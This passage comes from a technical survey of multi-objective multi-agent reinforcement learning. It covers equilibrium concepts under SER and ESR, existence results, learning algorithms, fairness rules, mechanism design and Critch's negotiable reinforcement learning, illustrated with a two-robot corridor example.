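Under ESR, the same game has an equilibrium in which player 2 always chooses M and player 1 mixes evenly between L and R. The earlier comparison of the two criteria used this same mixture. Under SER, player 1 would switch from it to playing only L or only R.

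Rădulescu and colleagues also had simple learning agents play this game 10,000 times, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Each agent estimated the average vector for each of its actions, computed the mixture with the highest SER utility and occasionally tried a random action. The agents kept moving among a few joint actions, mainly L-R, R-L and M-M, even as the random exploration faded out.

### Recommendations from a shared device

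In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint action from a known distribution and shows each player only its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from its recommended action while the others follow theirs. Ordinary finite games always have a correlated equilibrium, and it can give every player more than some Nash equilibria do.

Under SER, the result depends on which outcomes a player averages over. In the single-signal version, the player averages only over the outcomes possible given the recommendation it received. This suits recommendations that stay in force for a while, as in Rădulescu and colleagues' example of an electricity price fixed for an hour while appliances decide every ten minutes whether to run. In the multi-signal version, recommendations change with every play and the player averages over all of them.

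In the game above, Rădulescu and colleagues propose recommending L-M with probability 0.75 and R-M with probability 0.25. Whether player 1 is told L or R, it knows that player 2 will choose M. L then gives player 1 (3,1) and R gives it (1,3), both worth 10, while M would give 8. Player 2 is always told M and expects (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75. Switching to L would give it 1.75 and switching to R would give it 3.75, so neither player gains from a different single action.

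No distribution is stable in the multi-signal version. When player 1 averages over all recommendations, it prefers to always play L or always play R. Player 2's best reply is always the opposite action, and player 1 then prefers to switch.

The experiments gave the same result. The agents followed the recommendations for 500 plays and then chose freely. Those that judged each recommendation separately returned to the recommended behaviour, while those that averaged over all recommendations drifted away from it.

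However, the single-signal example relies on a definition that considers only switches to another single action. If player 2 answered the recommendation M with an even mixture of M and R, its average would be (2,2), worth 4 instead of 3.75. The learners were free to mix but missed this improvement, perhaps because they rarely tried R after the first 500 plays. Recommending L-M and R-M equally often fixes this. Player 2 then expects (2,2) by following the recommendation and cannot do better by mixing. Player 1 still gets 10 because it judges the two recommendations separately rather than by their average. A single-signal correlated equilibrium can therefore still exist where no Nash equilibrium does.

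Randomised changes also matter in another of Rădulescu and colleagues' games, where L-L gives (4,1), M-M gives (3,2) and R-R gives (1,3), with the same two utility functions. They list all three as Nash equilibria under SER, but player 2 could do better at L-L by playing M one time in six. Because L-M gives (1,2), the average payoff would be about (3.5, 1.17), which raises player 2's utility from 4 to 4.08. A similar change raises a player's utility at R-R, so only M-M meets their definition of a Nash equilibrium. Their learners nevertheless ended at one of the three about 95% of the time. A device that recommended L-L and M-M equally often raised the players' average utilities from 13.98 and 4.38 to about 15 and 5, mostly by keeping them away from R-R and from mismatched actions.

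### Conditions under which an equilibrium exists

The shape of the utility functions determines whether SER causes trouble. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, prove that a finite one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

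u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)} for every λ between 0 and 1

The product of two non-negative scores is quasiconcave, but the sum of their squares is not, because (4,0) and (0,4) each give 16 while their average, (2,2), gives 8. Economists often assume quasiconcave utility because it describes people who prefer a balance to an extreme.

The proof treats each way of randomising as a single action in a new game with infinitely many actions. A known theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such a game when each player's payoff is continuous and is quasiconcave in the player's own choice. Averaging is linear in a player's own probabilities, so a quasiconcave utility function makes the payoff quasiconcave in those probabilities.

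The condition must hold for every player. In the L-M-R game, player 2 satisfies it and player 1 does not. The opposite shape offers no such guarantee, even if all players have it. Ropke and colleagues prove this with two players who both use the sum of squares:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2,0); (1,0) | (1,0); (0,2) |
| B | (0,1); (2,0) | (0,2); (0,1) |

The first vector in each cell goes to the row player. With a strictly convex utility such as this one, a player mixes two actions only if both give it the same average vector. Here the two vectors always differ, because action A gives each player a reward only in the first objective and action B only in the second. Each player must therefore use a single action, and in every cell one of them would rather switch.

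When equilibria exist under both criteria, they need not be the same. Ropke and colleagues construct a game where the two sets of equilibria have no member in common, and the corridor is another example. Suppose both robots value a vector at the product of its scores. Under ESR, Fast-Slow is worth 16, Slow-Fast 12 and the extremes 0, so both mixed-speed policies are stable, but neither is stable under SER. From Fast-Slow, A would do better to drive Fast on only five runs out of six, for an average of (3.33, 5), worth 16.7. In the only equilibrium under SER, A drives Fast on about 61% of runs and B on about 41%, for an average of about (4.42, 4.38), worth 19.4.

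If no player randomises and payoffs are deterministic, a joint action has the same utility under SER and ESR. Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in single actions under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR, whatever the utility functions. The converse can fail, as it does in Fast-Slow, but it holds if all utility functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never better than the better of the two. A player then gains nothing by mixing.

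This result yields an algorithm for quasiconvex utilities that computes each player's utility in every cell of the payoff table and keeps the cells from which no player would switch. The result holds under SER, under ESR, and when some players use one criterion and some the other. Extra objectives add almost no computation, but the table may contain no cell from which every player would decline to switch.

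Players with other utilities may need to mix when their criteria differ. In an example from the same paper, two residents share a small gym, and each trains either cardio or strength. The first judges each workout separately and always prefers cardio. The second, an athlete, judges the average across workouts and values the product of the two benefits. When the first resident does cardio, the athlete gets (4, 1) from cardio and (1, 4) from strength, each worth 4. Splitting sessions evenly gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), worth 6.25. In the only equilibrium, the first resident always does cardio and the athlete splits sessions evenly.

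### Learning an equilibrium

The existence results for SER concern one-shot games. For sequential problems, Lin and colleagues provide algorithms for agents with linear utilities. If the agents' weights are known, the algorithm learns an equilibrium of the single weighted game. In each episode it computes two estimates for every agent, an optimistic one of what the agent could get by changing its policy and a pessimistic one of what it gets now. The largest difference bounds how far the current joint policy is from equilibrium, and the algorithm returns the joint policy with the smallest bound. To come within ε of a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, it needs a number of episodes that grows roughly as

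H⁴S²A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and A is the number of joint actions.

Often nobody knows the weights in advance. The signal controllers at two neighbouring junctions, for example, may need a different balance between throughput and fairness at rush hour than at night. Lin and colleagues' second algorithm first explores without any weights, going where its estimates of the rewards or the next state are still uncertain. It then uses the learned model to compute an equilibrium for any list of weights. One round of exploration is enough for all lists at once, including those chosen after seeing the data, and the number of episodes grows at the same rate as for a single known list. This works because the state changes and reward vectors do not depend on the weights.

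They tested a version of this algorithm on four small problems with two agents and two objectives. The table shows the Nash gap, the most that either agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, averaged over 60 random lists of weights and ten repetitions. The last column gives the lowest gap among four other methods, which explored at random or were guided by particular weights.

| Problem | Objectives | Two-phase algorithm | Best alternative |
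|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | Captures, movement cost | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| Traffic signals | Throughput, fairness between queues | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| Resource race | Red items, blue items | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Negotiation | Material gain, cooperation | 5.8 | 18.5 |

The two-phase algorithm also gave the agents higher average utility in all four problems. But Lin and colleagues designed each problem to contain a valuable option that undirected exploration rarely finds, such as keeping a main road's traffic light green for 20 steps. When they made these options easy to reach, the advantage disappeared. The reported gaps are lower bounds, because the test searches for profitable changes and may miss some.

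The guarantees have practical limits. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of agents. A central learner has to choose every agent's actions during exploration. Both algorithms also assume an exact solver for the Nash equilibria of general games, and computing these equilibria can be very slow. The solver returns one equilibrium for each list of weights, and the guarantee doesn't determine which. With both corridor weights at 0.5, it could return Fast-Fast or Slow-Slow.

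### When agents do not know one another's utilities

An agent may know its own utility function but not the others'. Suppose A weights throughput at 0.5. If B drives Fast, A gets 5 from Fast and 3.5 from Slow. If B drives Slow, A gets 4 from Fast and 5 from Slow. A's best speed therefore depends on B's priorities. Suppose B's weight on throughput is either 0.7, in which case it will drive Fast, or 0.3, in which case it will drive Slow. A should then drive Fast only if it thinks the probability that B's weight is 0.7 is above 0.4.

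A Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends stability to this situation: each agent does as well as it can, given its own utility function and its beliefs about the others'. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* argues that agents which act separately need access to one another's utility functions, or a model of them, to reach such an equilibrium. Its method learns the model while all agents train together, and each agent then acts on its own observations and utility function. The agents must reveal their utilities during training, which competing owners may refuse to share or may misreport.

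### Where algorithms exist

How much a designer can compute depends on what is known about the agents' utilities:

| Utilities | Does an equilibrium exist? | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, known weights | Always | Solvers for ordinary games, applied to the weighted rewards |
| Linear, weights known only after exploration | Always | Lin and colleagues' two-phase algorithm, for small problems |
| Nonlinear and known, ESR, one-shot game | Always | Solvers for ordinary games, applied to the utilities |
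| Nonlinear and known, SER, one-shot game | If all are continuous and quasiconcave | A search for single-action equilibria if all are quasiconvex; otherwise no general method with a guarantee |
| Private, but available during training | Depends on the game and the criterion | Learned models of the other agents |

Sequential problems are harder when utilities are nonlinear. Under ESR, an agent that judges the whole run must account for the rewards it has already collected. For example, an operator who values the product of throughput and safety should care more about safety late in a run that has been fast but dangerous. Lin and colleagues avoid this by applying the utility function to each step's reward and summing the results, which restores an ordinary game but generally expresses a different preference. Rădulescu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that little was known about equilibria in sequential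 problems under SER.

Felten and colleagues observed that few methods exist for settings where agents have individual rewards and their utilities are entirely unknown. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium still exists, but there may be very many, so a designer who wants to offer the owners a choice would need a representative set. The two-phase algorithm can generate candidates by trying many lists of weights, but Lin and colleagues caution that it may miss some equilibria.

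## How one joint behaviour is chosen from the undominated set

Most learned fronts contain several joint policies, and a search for stable outcomes can also end with several, but a team can carry out only one at a time. Choosing one requires preferences beyond Pareto dominance. The operator can state these preferences before learning, after seeing the front, or gradually during learning.

### Before, after or during learning

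An operator who states preferences before learning has to supply a complete utility function, including trade-offs that may never arise. The agents then need to learn only one joint policy, but the operator learns nothing about the alternatives. For example, with a throughput weight of 0.55, successful training produces Fast-Fast, and the operator never finds out that Fast-Slow exists or that a weight of 0.45 would have produced the opposite extreme. Rădulescu and colleagues also point out that a non-linear utility function can make the learning problem intractable, so an operator who can write one down exactly may still not want to train on it.

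An operator who waits for the front can choose by comparing actual results, without a formula. The front also shows how much of one objective the operator must give up to gain more of the other. Moving from Fast-Fast to Fast-Slow loses 6 points of throughput and gains 4 of safety, and moving on to Slow-Slow loses another 4 of throughput and gains another 6 of safety. The choice can also reveal something about the operator's utility, since anyone who strictly prefers Fast-Slow cannot have a linear one. However, finding a whole set of joint policies takes extra training, and a large set is hard to read. If the options form a continuous range, the operator needs an algorithm's help to choose, and Rădulescu and colleagues note that such algorithms usually don't guarantee finding the best option.

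Interactive methods ask the operator questions during learning and use the answers to narrow the search. The operator doesn't have to specify a full utility function, and training takes less work than learning the full front, but the outcome can depend on what the algorithm assumes about the operator's preferences. Suppose the algorithm has found the two extremes, and the operator says that Fast-Fast is better than Slow-Slow. If the algorithm assumes a weighted sum, this answer implies a throughput weight of at least 0.5. Fast-Fast is the best joint policy for every such weight, so the search can end before the operator sees Fast-Slow. If the algorithm assumes only that more of each objective is better, the same answer eliminates Slow-Slow but leaves Fast-Slow as a candidate.

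The same problem affects a method by Wilson and co-workers that Rădulescu and colleagues describe. The method uses some preferences that users have stated in advance to search only for joint policies that could still be best. This is often much faster than computing the full Pareto set, but the method relies on conditions that only linear utilities meet.

### Sum, minimum and product

Instead of comparing value vectors one by one, an operator can adopt a general rule. Three common rules give two different answers in the corridor:

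| Joint policy | Value vector | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Fast | (10,0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow-Slow | (0,10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-Slow | (4,4) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Slow-Fast | (3,4) | 7 | 3 | 12 |

The sum ranks either extreme above Fast-Slow, by 10 to 8. The minimum and the product rank Fast-Slow first and the extremes last. Each rule is a utility function, so choosing one means stating preferences, even if it feels like a technical choice.

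The rules also respond differently to changes of scale. If every throughput score grows tenfold because the operator records percentages, the sum selects Fast-Fast, just as equal weights did. The minimum becomes 4 for both Fast-Slow and Slow-Fast, so Slow-Fast ties with the joint policy that dominates it. The product gives the same ranking as before, because all four products grow tenfold, but that ranking depends on where the scale starts. If safety ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the products would be 100, 0, 56 and 42, and Fast-Fast would come first.

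### When the entries are different people's payoffs

Suppose again that A's owner cares only about throughput and B's owner only about safety, so each value vector lists two people's payoffs. The sum is then the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total regardless of who receives it. The minimum is the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The product is the Nash product from John Nash's theory of bargaining, provided each factor is measured as a person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. If each owner would get 2 without an agreement, Fast-Slow has a product of 2 × 2 = 4 and Slow-Fast has 1 × 2 = 2, while either extreme would leave one owner worse off than having no agreement.

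A single family of rules, called α-fairness, connects the three. For payoffs x₁, …, xₙ it maximises

Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

When α is 0, the rule is the sum of payoffs. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so it is replaced there by the sum of logarithms, which ranks positive payoffs in the same order as their product. As α grows, the rule approaches maximin. In the corridor, Fast-Slow scores higher than the extremes once α exceeds about 0.24, so even mild concern for the worse-off owner changes the choice.

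*Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2019) studies how a central controller can learn to satisfy such rules, for example when sharing a mobile phone base station among users. It shows that a rule that rises strictly with every person's payoff always selects a Pareto-optimal policy. The minimum does not rise strictly with every payoff, which is why it could tie Fast-Slow with Slow-Fast.

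Fairness also complicates learning. If a controller can serve only one of two users at a time and always faces the same situation, a deterministic policy always serves the same one. A fair policy must therefore either randomise or remember what each user has received, so that a user who has received nothing comes next. Agarwal and Aggarwal avoid memory by applying the rule to each user's long-run average reward. For concave rules that respond smoothly to small changes, they prove that their algorithm's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps. In the corridor, with a shared signal, the minimum and the product would both select the even coin if applied to averages, since its average is (5,5).

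Lorenz dominance requires less than any of these rules and leaves some pairs unranked. It adds to Pareto dominance the principle that moving part of the difference from a richer person to a poorer one, with no loss in total, is an improvement. The comparison sorts each vector from the lowest payoff to the highest and takes running totals. One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's.

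| Joint policy | Payoffs | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Fast | (10,0) | (0,10) |
| Slow-Slow | (0,10) | (0,10) |
| Fast-Slow | (4,4) | (4,8) |
| Slow-Fast | (3,4) | (3,7) |
| Even coin | (5,5) | (5,10) |

Without the coin, Lorenz dominance, like Pareto dominance, discards only Slow-Fast. Fast-Slow is fairer than the extremes, but its total is 2 points lower, and Lorenz dominance does not determine whether the fairness is worth the loss. With the coin, Lorenz dominance discards every other option. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that agents who agree on this weak notion of fairness could compute the remaining set and negotiate over it. Sorting makes sense only if a point means the same to each person, so the method does not apply to one operator's throughput and safety scores.

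### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

The best-known argument for a weighted sum of people's payoffs is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Its main assumptions are that every person ranks gambles by expected utility, that a planner who chooses on their behalf does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, which set how much each person counts.

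A planner who uses the product must give up one of these assumptions. If the planner multiplies average payoffs (SER), the even coin is worth 25, although Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow are each worth 0. An expected-utility planner cannot rank a gamble above both of its equally good outcomes. If the planner multiplies the payoffs of each run (ESR), the coin is worth 0, while a certain payoff of (5,5) is worth 25. Each owner is indifferent between these two options because both have an expected payoff of 5, so the planner violates the last assumption.

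People disagree about whether this counts against the product or the theorem. Many think that tossing a coin is fairer than favouring one owner, and they would reject the assumption that a planner's ranking must follow expected utility.

### When each agent follows a different optimal joint policy

Even when everyone agrees on the rule, several joint policies may tie for first. Under equal weights, Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow share the highest score, 5. If A plays its part of Slow-Slow and B plays its part of Fast-Fast, each robot correctly carries out its part of an optimal joint policy, but the result is Slow-Fast, the only dominated joint policy in the corridor.

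If each robot independently picks one of the two optimal joint policies at random, their choices match half the time and the average score is 4.375 instead of 5. With ten agents choosing this way, all of them pick the same policy only once in 512 attempts on average.

A single operator can prevent this by telling every robot which joint policy to use, or by giving them all the same tie-break, such as choosing higher throughput. Neither works if the robots come from different suppliers with different tie-breaks. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) discuss this in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* as the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners. One approach trains an agent with a range of partner types. The agent then classifies each new partner by its past actions and responds with a suitable policy. This method depends on sufficiently varied training partners, and in the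 corridor it would also require that only one robot adapts. If they start at Slow-Fast and each copies the other's last speed, they alternate between Fast-Slow and Slow-Fast forever.

Agents with different utilities need more than a tie-break to agree on a joint policy. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two ways to agree before acting. The agents can look for a stable joint policy, which no agent has a reason to abandon. But there may be several, and an agent that expects to meet the others again might disrupt the agreed one to strengthen its position next time. Alternatively, the agents can negotiate a binding deal. This also allows unstable joint policies, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that something enforces the deal.

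Negotiation may also never end. Rădulescu and colleagues report a theorem by Igarashi and Roijers about agents that form coalitions, where all members of a coalition receive the same reward vector. With a single objective, the agents can always be divided into stable coalitions, meaning that no group would rather break away and form its own. With two objectives, there may be no stable division, even if the agents' weights differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so agents could keep switching partners without reaching an agreement. The theorem concerns which agents work together, so it does not show that a fixed team must fail to agree. In practice, stable coalitions often formed when the agents' utilities were linear.

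### Announcing a move in advance

A simple way to coordinate is for one agent to announce its move first. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, using five games where two agents receive the same vector. In all five games, including the L-M-R game, the first agent values the sum of the squared entries and the second values their product, both applied to averages. The agents take turns as leader. The leader announces an action and must then play it, and the follower responds.

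In the cooperative version, each agent uses one policy whether it leads or follows, and the follower adjusts that policy after hearing the announcement. In the self-interested version, each agent learns separate policies for leading and for responding to each possible announcement. Ropke and colleagues had the agents play each game 5,000 times and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

Cooperative announcements made learning moderately faster in the games that have a Nash equilibrium, and mostly led to the same outcomes as no announcements. In the two games without one, the agents' utilities varied less before reaching their final level. Announcing a full list of action probabilities instead of a single action gave similar results.

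Self-interested announcements changed the outcomes more. In one of the games with three actions, there are three equilibria in single actions:

| Behaviour | Average vector | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-L | (4,1) | 17 | 4 |
| M-M | (3,2) | 13 | 6 |
| R-R | (1.5,3) | 11.25 | 4.5 |
| Alternating L-L and M-M | (3.5,1.5) | 14.5 | 5.25 |

Each agent prefers a different one of the first two equilibria. When leading, each learned to announce its part of the equilibrium it preferred, so the agents alternated between the two. With equal turns, each agent gets a utility between what it would get from one equilibrium and from the other, and neither gains by leaving the cycle. Turn-taking produced a compromise without anyone having to compare the two agents' utilities.

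Agents using the same version also ended up at R-R more often than silent agents did, although both agents in a pair would be better off at M-M. Ropke and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns two equilibria, one for each role, is about twice as likely to learn the bad one.

The leader could also learn whether to announce anything. In some runs with several equilibria, one agent learned always to announce and the other never to, which was enough to coordinate the alternation. In other runs, the agents settled on one habit early and kept it. The games were small and all used the same pair of utility functions. The rules also bound the leader to its announcements, so the follower could rely on them.

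### When agents may misreport

An agent that reports how much it values each outcome may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the robots' owners ask a planner to choose the joint policy with the highest total value in euros. Throughput is worth 1 euro a point to A's owner, and safety is worth 0.80 euros a point to B's owner. Fast-Fast has the highest total, at 10 euros, and Slow-Slow is next, at 8. If B's owner claims that safety is worth 1.60 euros a point, the reported total for Slow-Slow rises to 16. The planner then chooses Slow-Slow, and B's owner gains 8 euros in real value.

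Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies rules under which participants gain nothing from such lies. The standard scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each participant for the loss that its report causes the others. If B's owner lies, A's owner gets 0 euros instead of 10, so B's owner is charged 10 euros for an outcome worth only 8 to them. If both owners report honestly, the planner chooses Fast-Fast and B's owner pays nothing. A's owner pays 8 euros, the value that B's owner loses, and is still 2 euros ahead.

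Rădulescu and colleagues identify two requirements that are hard to meet with learning agents. The planner needs a guarantee that the chosen joint policy is optimal or nearly optimal, which few learning algorithms offer. Participants must also state their preferences exactly, which people often cannot do when outcomes involve several objectives.

Some practical cases avoid these problems. In a public tender for road maintenance that Rădulescu and colleagues describe, contractors know their own costs, and the road authority wants to limit both costs and traffic delays. For any fixed weighting of the two, suitable payments make it best for contractors to report their costs honestly. The authority can therefore compute the best plans for many weightings and choose among them afterwards. However, the guarantee covers each weighting separately, so a contractor might still gain by misreporting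 if the reported costs influence which weighting the authority picks. Truthful mechanisms also exist for one non-linear case, in which each participant wants to maximise one objective while getting at least a set level of the others.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

The people involved may disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want, and this affects whether they can fix their weights permanently. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who build one machine to act for both. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both people, each judging by their own beliefs.

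Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any history of observations, the machine maximises

w₁P₁(observations) E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(observations) E₂[U₂]

Pⱼ is the probability that person j's beliefs assigned to the observations so far, taking the machine's actions as given. Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the utility person j now expects. The machine therefore gives more priority to people whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

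In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. They start with equal weights, and the robot sees red:

- Alice's priority becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- Bob's priority becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
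- Rescaled to sum to one, the priorities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the robot had seen green, Bob would have got it. A second observation with the same predictions would shift the priorities further, to about 0.99 and 0.01.

Before the robot looks, both people prefer this arrangement to an equal split, because each expects to win with probability 0.9 and so expects a utility of 27 rather than 20. No fixed weights give both people 27. The robot always gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives Alice the cake if her weight is above two thirds. At the two borderline weights the robot may break ties by colour, but at least one person still expects less than 27.

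The proof treats the weights as if they were the probabilities of a hidden coin toss that determines whose picture of the world is true and whose utility counts. Nobody believes the coin exists, but the best policy is the same as if it did. Maximising the weighted sum is then an ordinary problem for one decision-maker who is unsure how the coin fell. Each observation changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

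The claim that weights can be settled once is therefore only partly true. Alice and Bob can fix their starting weights and the rule for updating them, but the priorities that guide each decision have to change. If they share the same beliefs, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the priorities stay constant, which gives his weighted sum as a special case.

It is less clear that an outsider should consider the shifting policy better. The policy is a bet between Alice and Bob, who cannot both be right about the odds. Because one person always gets the whole cake, anyone who judges the policy by a single set of probabilities expects a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for an equal split. The policy also works only if the loser cannot change it. Once the robot has seen red, for example, Bob would rather split the cake.

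Critch presents the result as a first step towards a theory of negotiation. The result assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. It does not determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal. Misreporting is again a problem, because during negotiations Alice may overstate how well she could do without an agreement or misstate her beliefs.

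### Whether the order should stay partial

If the operator has to choose in the end, the agents may not need to keep the objectives separate. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising a single reward number could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. They write that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually generalise.

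Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single-number reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They object that a weighted sum cannot select every Pareto-optimal policy, and that an agent given only one number has no information about the separate objectives to help it adapt when priorities change. An agent that learns about each objective can switch to a suitable policy almost at once.

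The first of these objections applies more to weighted sums than to single numbers in general. A designer who rewards the robots after each run with the product of their two scores is using a single number, and Fast-Slow earns the most. But no single reward per run can express a preference for the shared coin over both Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow, because the coin's expected reward is the average of theirs. An operator who ranks behaviours by the product of their average scores has this preference. A single reward per run can therefore reproduce any ranking of the four joint policies, but not every reasonable ranking of their mixtures.

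Vamplew and colleagues also cite evidence from biology. Brain signals that track the value of food are stronger when an animal is hungry, and the value of drinking rises with thirst. They argue that if the brain has a common currency for its goals, its exchange rates depend on the situation. But a single reward could also depend on how hungry the animal is, so this evidence is stronger against fixed weights than against using a single reward.

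An operator can make a final choice without a complete ranking, so the need to choose is not a strong objection to a partial order. Ropke and colleagues assume that every agent has a utility function, and hence a complete ranking, because an agent must eventually be able to pick one of the available vectors. But an operator who picks Fast-Slow has at most placed it above the other three. Six of the 12 tie-free completions of the dominance order put Fast-Slow first, each ranking the other three differently, and the choice does not require the operator to hold any one of the six.

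Under an incomplete ranking, repeated choices can lead to a dominated joint policy. Suppose the operator runs Fast-Slow, switches to Fast-Fast because neither is better, and later switches to Slow-Fast for the same reason. Each switch is between incomparable joint policies, but Fast-Slow dominates Slow-Fast. A complete ranking would prevent this, but so would the simpler rule of never switching to a joint policy outside the Pareto set.

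The main argument for leaving the order partial during learning is that people can see the trade-offs when they choose later. Vamplew and colleagues add that a later choice can also be made by people better suited to make it. The engineers who train a self-driving car have to balance travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. They are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the results. If they fix the weights before training, whoever is responsible cannot clearly see what the alternatives were.

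Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The system learns a set of policies that covers all the utility functions its users might have, somebody selects one, and the system carries it out. A reviewer then examines the results, either after an incident or at regular intervals. If the trade-off was wrong, the reviewer can select another policy from the set without retraining. If the estimates of the outcomes were wrong, the system needs more training, and if an objective was missing, it needs a new model. Reviewers can also check what a different trade-off would have produced, which they could not do from a record of single rewards. The cycle helps only if the objectives measure the right things and the learned set contains the compromise that people want.

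Sometimes a system has to choose before it can consult a person. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage and production. If the system can detect that people's preferred trade-off is unknown, it can refer the decision to someone responsible or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, and the system has to act on some ranking that people can review only afterwards.
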